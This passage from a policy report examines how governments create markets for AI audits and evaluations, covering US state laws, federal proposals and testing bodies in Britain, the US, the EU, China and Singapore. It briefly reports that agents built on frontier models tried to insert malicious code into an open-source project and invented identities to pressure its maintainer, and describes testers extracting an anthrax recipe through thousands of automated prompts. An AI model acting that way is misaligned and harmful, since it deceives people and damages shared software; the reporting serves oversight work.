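Eighteen months is too short to agree on a standard through the usual standards process, judging by how long ISO and Europe's standards bodies have taken. So the first Illinois auditors will have to decide for themselves what "substantially complied" means, and two of them could reasonably disagree about whether the same company complied.

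Auditors may also struggle to look beyond a developer's documents. The Act entitles them to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, which is more than most outside evaluators can see now. But it doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or access to models, and a developer can make auditors read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes. If Chiodo is right that auditors mostly need access to people, what they can check will depend heavily on how developers interpret "materials".

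### Why California and New York dropped the same requirement

California considered this kind of audit before Illinois did. An early version of SB 53 would have made the state's large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The results would have gone to California's Attorney General. Legislators removed the clause before the bill became law in 2025.

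California AI bills have repeatedly lost their audit requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, lists several bills that started with compulsory audits. SB 243, on companion chatbots, became law without them. SB 503, on bias in health-care AI, lost its audits and was still waiting for a vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which aimed to protect children from harmful chatbots and had at one stage included an audit requirement. By the time of the hearing, California hadn't enacted any bill requiring an independent audit of AI.

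The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct, a way to confirm auditors' credentials, and enough resources for complex audits. The committee inferred that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the absence of any framework for deciding who could do them and how, rather than a lack of interest.

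This is the circular explanation in a legislature's words, but the letter's purpose complicates it. The business groups wrote it to oppose AB 1405, a bill to set up a public list of auditors and rules for their independence. When SB 813 proposed to add standards and a way to recognise the best auditors, TechNet opposed that too, and the Chamber opposed it unless legislators amended it. TechNet feared that states would adopt incompatible definitions of good practice, and it pointed to similar plans in Ohio and Connecticut. The Chamber doubted that the seven commissioners in the July version could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Still, a shortage of qualified auditors can't be the groups' only reason for opposing a mandate if they also oppose plans to qualify auditors.

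*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of the audit clause from New York's RAISE Act to industry influence. It reports that the clause was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations. MultiState reports that New York aligned its bill with California's law a few months after California passed it. California's law doesn't require audits, so the decision to match it would have made New York's audit clause hard to keep, whatever anyone thought of the auditors.

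Illinois also faced a strong technology lobby, but Anthropic and OpenAI weren't part of it. OpenAI has endorsed using the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Developers that already have to publish a safety framework in California may also not mind much if someone checks that they follow it, particularly when they write the framework themselves and have until 2028 to prepare. The number of qualified auditors probably didn't change much between 2025 and May 2026, so politics seems to explain the different outcome in Illinois better than the supply of auditors does.

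Two California bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, combined the creation of auditors with the duty to be audited. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them in July, the bills would have the Attorney General write professional standards for auditors and require chatbot operators to buy an audit every year. In mid-September, GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) still listed the annual audit among that bill's requirements. Putting both steps in one bill avoids imposing the duty without providing for standards, but operators could be unable to comply if the Attorney General is late in writing them.

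### California's auditors

On 9 September, Newsom signed the two bills about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, creates the status of "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for private assessors that the state recognises as experts in judging the risks of an AI system or model.

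By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how assessors apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs), what they must show, and when they can lose that status. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO can lose its status for poor cybersecurity or for misleading the state, among other things. The law sets no date for approving the first IVO.

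Under Section 8898.4, the law doesn't require anyone who develops, sells or uses AI to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard that the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives a company a fairly weak reason to buy an audit, since a good one might have helped its defence even without this law.

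CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under an earlier version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, which had been the main incentive for developers to seek certification.

Lawmakers also removed the commission that was supposed to write standards for AI audits. The July version called for two sets of standards, one for checking whether an AI system met the minimum legal requirements and another for systems that went well beyond them. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, had praised the plan because a standing body could keep standards up to date. Under the final law, the agency has to consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the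 legislature. The agency identifies and considers existing standards, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. This is a sensible start when nobody knows which methods are best, but two IVOs with the same status could use quite different tests.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. By January 2029 the same agency must set up a public registry, where people can also report misconduct. From then on, nobody can offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the duties of registered auditors. For example, they can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, and they must sign a statement that the audit followed the law. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because California's accountancy board already regulates them.

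A registry makes it easier to find auditors and exclude dishonest ones, but it doesn't show that a registered auditor can tell whether a model is dangerous. It could also slightly reduce the supply of auditors, if academics or small evaluators decide that registration isn't worth the trouble for an occasional audit. Registering will take less work for accounting firms, which may help them win audits from specialists.

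### Connecticut's incentive

Connecticut's SB 5 includes a pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations. Companies don't have to use one, but being certified by one helps them in court. The pilot is closer to the original idea behind SB 813 than California's final law is.

The incentive will attract more clients if companies expect to lose more in court. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot company expects lawsuits to cost it $4 million a year and certification to cut that by a quarter. It should be willing to pay up to $1 million a year for a certificate. A company that expects to lose $400,000 a year would pay no more than $100,000 for the same reduction, which wouldn't buy even a level 1 audit of a frontier model.

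The incentive is therefore most useful for AI that causes frequent, provable harm. It does little for catastrophic risks, where liability works poorly. Connecticut's pilot may give assessors experience and income, but the income probably won't come from checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

| Law | Does anyone have to buy an assessment? | How does the state approve assessors? | What does an assessment do in a private lawsuit? |
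|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | It doesn't | The Act doesn't specify |
| California SB 813 | No | Criteria due by January 2028 | Relevant but not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | No | Compulsory registration from January 2029 | Covered by SB 813 |
| Connecticut SB 5 pilot | No | Up to five IVOs | Helps a certified company |

### Could Illinois supply California's clients?

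California could supply a few auditors for Illinois. The Illinois law doesn't stop a developer from hiring an IVO from California, and California's approval would be good evidence of competence. Both states let the developer pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Their requirements for safety frameworks are also nearly the same, so an auditor could examine one framework for both. SB 813 directs California's agency to avoid duplication by accepting similar audits where practicable.

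But California may not publish its criteria until the day the Illinois duty begins, and it will then need time to consider applications, so Illinois's first auditors will probably have no state approval. When California does start approving IVOs, firms that have already completed an Illinois audit will be among the strongest applicants. Experience in Illinois may therefore determine which auditors California approves.

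Testing laboratories also won't have many clients. In the earlier example, a laboratory needed twelve clients a year at $1 million each to break even. If the Illinois law covers six developers and one laboratory wins all of them, it still needs six more clients, perhaps chatbot companies that want protection in Connecticut.

An Illinois audit, however, mostly involves reading records, checking controls and comparing them with a framework, which a firm can do without a laboratory, expensive computing or biologists. The duty to be audited could therefore greatly increase the number of people who can audit a developer's procedures while adding hardly any who can test its models.

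The main exception depends on developers' own promises. One of the ten topics in an Illinois framework is how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. For each new model, the developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. If a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test every major model before release, the auditor has to check that they did, and breaking the promise can lead to a fine. Evaluators would then have more dependable work. But the Act also lets a developer promise almost no outside testing.

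### What Congress might do

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create the auditors and the duty to be audited at the same time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and punish violations. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year.

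According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the draft, the IVO would check whether a developer had complied with the law and whether its framework, governance and efforts to reduce risk were adequate. An Illinois auditor can report that a company followed its framework without deciding whether the framework is weak, but a federal IVO would have to decide that too. Developers would also have to give IVOs access to their staff, which the Illinois law doesn't expressly require. The Center would receive the results and could refer problems to the US Attorney General.

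This would produce a better audit, but it is harder to introduce. An auditor needs some measure of adequacy, and nobody has a good one for risks such as loss of control. Also, if the Center were slow to license the first IVOs, developers would have a duty they couldn't fulfil, and Congress would have the same reason to postpone it as the EU had for its high-risk rules. Illinois avoided this problem by not requiring a licence, but as a result it has little control over who does the audits.

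Anthropic wants an even stronger requirement. In 2024 it thought outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but it wasn't obvious to the company which standards would work, so it wanted people to try out a testing regime first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

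A framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay would give developers only six months after enactment to start working with an independent evaluator. That is a third of the time Illinois allowed, and the work is more technical. The deadline might be feasible because there are so few developers that existing evaluators could do the first reviews. Anthropic also wants the government to publish standards for evaluators, consider licensing them, and help fund new ones. A company that expects to do well in such tests could gain by making its competitors take them, but the proposal does address both the supply of evaluators and the demand for them.

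None of these ideas had become federal law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and opponents had blocked a Senate bill to create an AI safety board. Levi and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. The White House's accord on AI is voluntary. Governors of the states that have acted want Congress to do more, and Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the California bills.

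Federal opposition alone doesn't cancel a state law. But under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. A federal AI law could therefore end the Illinois audits, depending on how Congress writes it.

Illinois has planned for a federal law that leaves state laws in place. Developers will be able to follow federal rules instead of the state's if Illinois officials designate those rules as equivalent. California and New York have similar arrangements, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois added the condition that the federal rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own. This should stop developers from using a weak federal scheme to avoid an audit, but it wouldn't preserve the audit requirement if Congress overrode the state's law altogether.

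Whether the duty survives matters more to auditors than whether it comes from Illinois or Washington. If Congress replaced the Illinois law with the Great American AI Act, an auditor would need a federal licence but would audit the same clients twice as often. If Congress overrode the states without requiring audits, those clients could stop hiring auditors. The founder in the earlier one-year example needed to be at least 70% confident that a mandate would arrive. A founder who thinks there is a 40% chance that Congress will cancel the Illinois duty without replacing it can be only 60% confident, and would do better to wait.

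## Can governments do the testing themselves?

Governments can do some of the testing, and several already do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in about two years, without waiting for a commercial testing market or a legal mandate. Frontier AI suits public testing fairly well because few companies make the most capable models, so a few hundred staff could plausibly cover them. But British and American testers still need permission from a developer or the White House, and the public sees only part of their findings.

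### Britain's testers

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of government computing. It began work in November 2023 and had evaluated over 30 models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). At 15 models a year, that is about £4.4 million of funding per model, roughly ten times the highest estimate for a level 1 audit, but much of the budget pays for research, grants and advice to ministers, so the tests themselves cost less.

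The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such test. Four experts asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. Without the automated prompts, they would have recorded that the model refuses dangerous biology requests. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the developers to fix.

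Public money matters for this kind of work. In July the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests*, 2026). A non-profit that relies on free credits can't always keep a test running until the model succeeds.

Government testers can also have accidents. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during the institute's routine tests. The agents also invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

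The institute's main weakness is that it can't compel a developer to hand over a model. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim was to ensure that US systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model.

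The Straits Times reported that the White House soon dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The institute had lost access for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Even an interruption that short could use up all the time testers get with a model before launch.

British politicians have since promised the institute more money but no new powers. The October budget included an extra £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. He presented this as a principle for international talks, not as a bill, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate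 with Andy Burnham* (2026). In September the chair of the Commons science committee had asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

### America's unpublished framework

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The New York Times put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million, roughly a ninth of the British institute's. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including computing, that would pay for 40 people.

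On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the terms listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can also take part, including in classified facilities, which partly makes up for CAISI's small budget. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which the parties had updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

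By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. One model can go through several evaluations, so this figure isn't comparable with the British institute's and doesn't show that CAISI did more work for much less money.

An executive order of 2 June added a second route. It encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release (an earlier draft asked for 90) and forbids agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the framework covers.

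Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and Semafor reported that companies including Anthropic and Google hadn't seen the details before a briefing a few days later. The administration still hasn't published it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review applies only to closed models, which stay under the developer's tight control. Leaving out open models is odd, because nobody can recall one once people have downloaded its weights, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model if a problem turns up later.

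In September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked the President to release the framework, though they accepted that some details might have to stay secret. They argued in their letter (ARI, 2026) that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage and leaves Congress to write AI laws without seeing how the government's review works. Private evaluators also can't train staff or design tests to meet requirements they haven't read.

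The government has also used compulsory powers. In June, after some of Anthropic's partners reported ways around its safeguards, the administration imposed a temporary export control that limited foreigners' access, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and restored them on 1 July. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

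After June, a developer could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse a test. The American system therefore has an official who can act on a bad result, which most AI assurance lacks. But there is no published standard, so developers and outside assessors cannot know in advance what counts as a bad result.

### Europe's power to inspect

The EU has the clearest legal right to test. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk that deserves investigation.

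The Commission's AI Office does this work. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them write guidance, support research or promote the use of AI. The Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth €9.08 million for technical help, divided into six lots. Five covered particular risks, such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents.

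This arrangement gives private evaluators a customer that isn't a developer, but the sums are modest. The whole tender is worth about an eighth of the British institute's annual funding, and the average lot, at about €1.5 million, would cover less than a third of the annual fixed costs of the laboratory in the earlier example. The Commission also has to watch for conflicts of interest, because specialists who know a frontier model well often learned about it while working for its developer.

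### China's tests before launch

China has required tests since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies that don't offer their AI to the Chinese public, such as those that only use it internally, are exempt.

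The technical standard, first issued in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers political content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and the others include discrimination and violations of privacy. The assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them. 90% of those answers must be acceptable. In a separate sample of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%. In another sample of at least 300 that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

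This resembles the hypothetical certificate for a model that refuses dangerous biology requests, and it shows that a government can write a numerical standard for refusals. But the Chinese standard mostly measures other things. Its 2024 version told companies to pay attention to the risk that their models could help someone make biological weapons or could copy themselves, without setting a score for either. A chatbot could pass while giving dangerous help to someone who disguised the request.

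The company can carry out the assessment itself or pay an outside firm to do it. It submits the results to the regulator's local office, and officials also question the model directly. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had visited companies' offices to do so, and that some companies needed months of adjustments before they passed. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Products that only connect to a model that has already completed it need a lighter registration.

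The requirement has supported a business in which consultants, lawyers and state-linked institutes prepare question banks and paperwork for companies' filings. This is some evidence that a mandate creates business, but weaker evidence that it creates independent testers, because companies are allowed to assess their own models and an official makes the decision that matters. Companies therefore mainly need someone who can predict what the official will ask.

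| Testing body | Why developers give access | Resources | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | They agree to | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Over 30 models by December 2025 |
| US CAISI | They agree to, under some government pressure | About $10 million in 2026 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| EU AI Office | The law requires it | Over 125 staff in 2025 for all its duties; €9.08 million for contractors | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
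| Cyberspace Administration of China | They can't launch a public service without it | Companies carry out or pay for the main assessment | 346 services by March 2025 |

### Which audits should governments keep?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question by examining nine existing audit systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system of audits for large online platforms.

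The researchers rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on several factors, including market concentration, or how few companies dominate the market. Four other factors make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information is. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 across all the factors and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio devices both averaged 1.43. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where criticality and market concentration were high.

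From this pattern Stein and colleagues derive a procedure in three steps:

1. Judge how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, the auditor should be a public body or someone the public body appoints.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. A large number of audits that don't need sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the first two answers.

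Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses dangerous biology requests. A private firm could check this by sending a standard set of questions to the public version, since doing so reveals few secrets. Testing how much the model would help a weapon-maker with its safeguards off requires a version that few people should have, and produces results that few should read. Stein and colleagues would give that test to a public body or its appointed experts, and leave checks on the developer's security and internal procedures mostly to private auditors under public supervision. By this reasoning, Illinois has given private auditors a suitable task.

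The first step is harder to apply to AI as a whole. Stein and colleagues estimate advanced AI's average at between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that includes six of their nine industries. Someone who thinks AI is about as dangerous as an ordinary online platform can follow the same steps and arrive at a mostly private system. For hacking at least, the upper part of the range now looks more plausible than it did in 2024. The British institute recently found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could quickly complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person 20 hours.

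Market concentration favours public testing more clearly, because a government could manage a few AI developers even if it would struggle to inspect every radio. The researchers assumed six companies, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth. The standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is then 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5², or 1,875, compared with their figure of 1,500 for American nuclear power generation.

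### How many staff, and what access?

Stein and colleagues estimated staffing needs by taking the number of people who work on audits at each public body and scaling it to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. The estimates were 1,250 to 2,000 staff based on nuclear cybersecurity, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. Estimates based on several systems in which private auditors do most of the auditing were below 30. The researchers concluded that a public body closely involved in AI auditing would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction like the United States.

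This is a rough first estimate, as they acknowledge. The AI industry has grown enormously since, so the same method would now produce much larger numbers, although the amount of testing a model needs doesn't double when its sales do.

Counting the tests probably gives a better estimate of the staff needed. Stein and colleagues think a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. If six developers each release two major models a year, and a team of twelve spends a month testing each model for each of four threats, the work takes 576 person-months, or 48 full-time staff. Research, repeat tests and supervision of private auditors could easily triple that, but the total would still be only about 150 people. The British institute is already close to this size, but CAISI probably isn't.

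Access may be the greater shortage. In the nuclear, aviation and medical systems, the public body can get information on demand, but in accounting and power-grid security it can do so only when it suspects a problem. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend guaranteed access to models, facilities and security systems, with security clearances for people who handle the most sensitive material. The British institute describes its access to developers' methods as "privileged", but The New York Times reported that its researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained.

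The study describes who does the auditing in each industry but not whether the auditing works, an important limitation that it acknowledges. Its nine systems include the EU's platform audits, in which auditors avoided the hardest questions, and the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme, which officials suspended this year. In aviation, the government also does less of the auditing than the study's score suggests. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A public body that depends on a company's experts can end up approving what those experts tell it.

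### Secrets, pay and politics

The best argument for public testers is that some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would produce a working weapon, someone on the team has to know how such weapons work, and governments restrict that knowledge for good reason. The British institute employs people from the intelligence agencies and shares sensitive findings with those agencies. A private evaluator would need clearances and secure premises to do the same, and a developer might still prefer to show its model's weaknesses to a government.

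Public testers also don't need developers' fees, so they can't lose a client over a harsh report. They can still lose access to models wherever developers provide it voluntarily. A developer that disliked the British institute's findings could legally stop sending it models, which puts the institute in much the same position as METR in that respect, despite its far larger budget. The EU's AI Office is less exposed because it has a legal right of access, and this protection is probably the strongest reason to give a public tester that right.

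Pay limits have hurt recruitment less than one might expect. Staff below senior leadership at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining. Some staff call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. A government can recruit a hundred people on these terms but might struggle to find several hundred.

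Political control is a more serious concern. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. Two months later the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, including Anthropic's, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). If outsiders can't see the results, a company in a dispute with the government has reason to doubt even a fair test, and so does a competitor's customer.

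Access to unreleased models raises a similar worry. The developers used to decide which partners could use their most powerful models early, but they now need government approval for their choices, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. An official who finds a danger in a model can therefore also influence which businesses use it first. The White House says participation is voluntary, which CNBC's sources dispute.

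Publication has been limited in both countries. The British institute keeps much of its research private, though it published a report on the attack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. Security experts cited that report widely. CAISI's published evaluations are weighted toward Chinese models. The Wilson Center lists its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, all three of them Chinese. American customers can therefore read their government's findings about foreign competitors more easily than about the models they are most likely to use. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that CAISI's freedom to publish even this much was in doubt.

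Private evaluators have trouble publishing too. The MP Liam Byrne complained to Burnham in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. But private evaluators can at least object to redactions publicly, which civil servants usually can't do.

### Training a market or replacing it

Public testing has probably helped private evaluators so far. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. A new firm can use Inspect instead of spending months building its own tools, and can hire people who already know it. The institute has also committed over £15 million in research grants.

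Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further, crediting an ecosystem around the institute and the 2023 AI safety summit with 12,500 British jobs. That is too generous, because the figure is the government's 2024 count of jobs in the whole assurance market, and the institute, then about a year old, can't have created most of them. It more plausibly influenced the few specialist evaluators, such as Apollo Research.

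Government testing could also take work away from private testers. A developer that gets a thorough biology test free from the government has less reason to buy one. Governments and private testers also compete for the same few hundred specialists, so a public institute that hires another hundred will take many of them from the organisations it hopes to encourage, at least until universities and other employers train more.

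Government testing shows little sign yet of displacing private testing. Apollo Research, Andon Labs and METR have all assessed frontier models while the British institute was testing them too. But these evaluators depend largely on philanthropy, so their survival doesn't show that a commercial laboratory could compete with a free public service.

The older industries offer a more encouraging precedent. In aviation, medical devices and several kinds of cybersecurity, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies learned from continued access to companies, wrote more standardised guidance, and over time let private auditors do more of the work. Something similar could happen in AI if government testers publish their methods as they improve. That is easier for a test of coding ability than for one about anthrax, because published questions about anthrax could help someone trying to produce it.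 Developers can also train their models on any question that becomes public.

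## Can governments build the market without compelling anyone?

Governments can build the market without compulsion only up to a point. They can pay for new tests, help auditors prove their competence and introduce them to clients, which makes good audits easier to supply. Creating repeat demand is harder. Insurers and large customers can create it by refusing to do business with uncertified companies, but that is a private form of compulsion. The newest demand comes from unenforceable promises that frontier developers made in September 2026.

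### Britain's plan for a profession

In its roadmap of September 2025, the UK government set out to expand outside assurance without making anyone buy it. The government identified four barriers, which were the uncertain quality of services, a shortage of skilled staff, assessors' difficulty in getting information from clients, and a lack of innovation. Assessors need new methods as AI changes, but the market gives them little reason to invest in them, and Britain has few places where assessors can do research with AI developers.

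The list doesn't include a shortage of customers. The government did expect better quality to attract some, because a buyer who can recognise a good auditor has more reason to pay for one. That should work better for a hospital that wants to know whether its software is safe than for a developer that just wants a certificate.

The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying the individuals who do the work, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals.

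Certifying a method, such as a particular kind of bias audit, would make different firms' results easier to compare. But certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has put many firms off. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client. The government worried that certifying a method now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and make firms slower to replace it with a better one.

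Firms proved hard to accredit because their services vary so much that a single set of requirements would be hard to write, and because few standards exist for an accreditor to use. The British accreditation service, UKAS, was running a pilot for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, but such certification is only a small part of the market.

Certifying auditors seems a sensible place to start, because an auditor who understands how to test a model can learn new techniques as methods change and remain qualified. But a professional certificate needs good training courses, and the government thought it too early to set up a regulated profession. A certificate also doesn't give an auditor access to a developer's files.

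The government planned for a consortium of professional bodies and standards organisations to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and a list of the information each type of assessment requires. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The government's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity specialists.

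The list of information may be the most useful of these. Some assessments need only documents, while others need full access to a model's inner workings. If both sides knew in advance what an assessment required, the client could prepare the right records and the assessor could quote a realistic price. But the guidelines would be voluntary, so a developer could still refuse to follow them.

### What £11 million can buy

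The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. An earlier competition had awarded just over £500,000 to four teams that developed ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. The new fund is about 20 times larger but still small, enough to cover the fixed costs of the testing laboratory in the earlier example for a little over two years. The extra £120 million in Britain's October 2026 budget was for the AI Security Institute.

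Research grants can help with methods, the main constraint according to the rival explanation, but they don't give an assessor a steady income once the research ends.

A government could support the supply of audits by subsidising a laboratory directly. A grant of $3.5 million a year would let the laboratory in the earlier example break even with only its five voluntary clients. Alternatively, the government could add to demand by buying seven audits a year at $1 million each, which would bring the laboratory up to the twelve it needs. This would cost twice as much as the grant, but the public would get seven audits for its money. In either case the laboratory would depend on a budget that ministers can cut, so its founder would face much the same risk as one who is waiting for a law.

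### Singapore's introductions

Singapore has tried to help both sides of the market at once. In February 2025 its AI Verify Foundation, a government-backed non-profit, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested finished applications, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, rather than the underlying models.

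The foundation published its main lessons that May. The first was that testers have to decide which risks matter for a particular use, because a general test of a model gives little evidence of whether it will summarise a medical report correctly. Ready-made test data was rarely suitable, so testers had to produce their own, including unusual and hostile cases.

Testers also learned more when they checked the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. For example, a hospital tool might retrieve the wrong patient's record and then summarise it accurately. Someone who compares the summary only with the retrieved record would find nothing wrong. Many testers used a language model to grade the answers. This saved time, but people still had to check the grading.

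These lessons give some support to both explanations for the shortage of testing. Suitable tests didn't exist at the start, as the sceptics would expect, but the testers produced some within a few months once they had a client and access to a real system. The pilot is much weaker evidence about frontier models, because testing a hospital's summariser didn't involve checking whether it could escape human control.

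In July 2025 Singapore replaced the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents. It also used what testers had learned to draft a guide to testing applications for problems such as false answers and leaks of private data. Introductions save deployers and testers the work of finding each other, and a first project gives a testing firm work to show its next client. But the pilot had only 17 deployers for 16 testers, or about one client each. The market will grow if those clients return and pay the full price.

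### Paying auditors without knowing which are good

A government that subsidises audits also has to avoid paying for bad ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) presents a mathematical model of a government that wants careful audits but can't tell careful auditors from careless ones.

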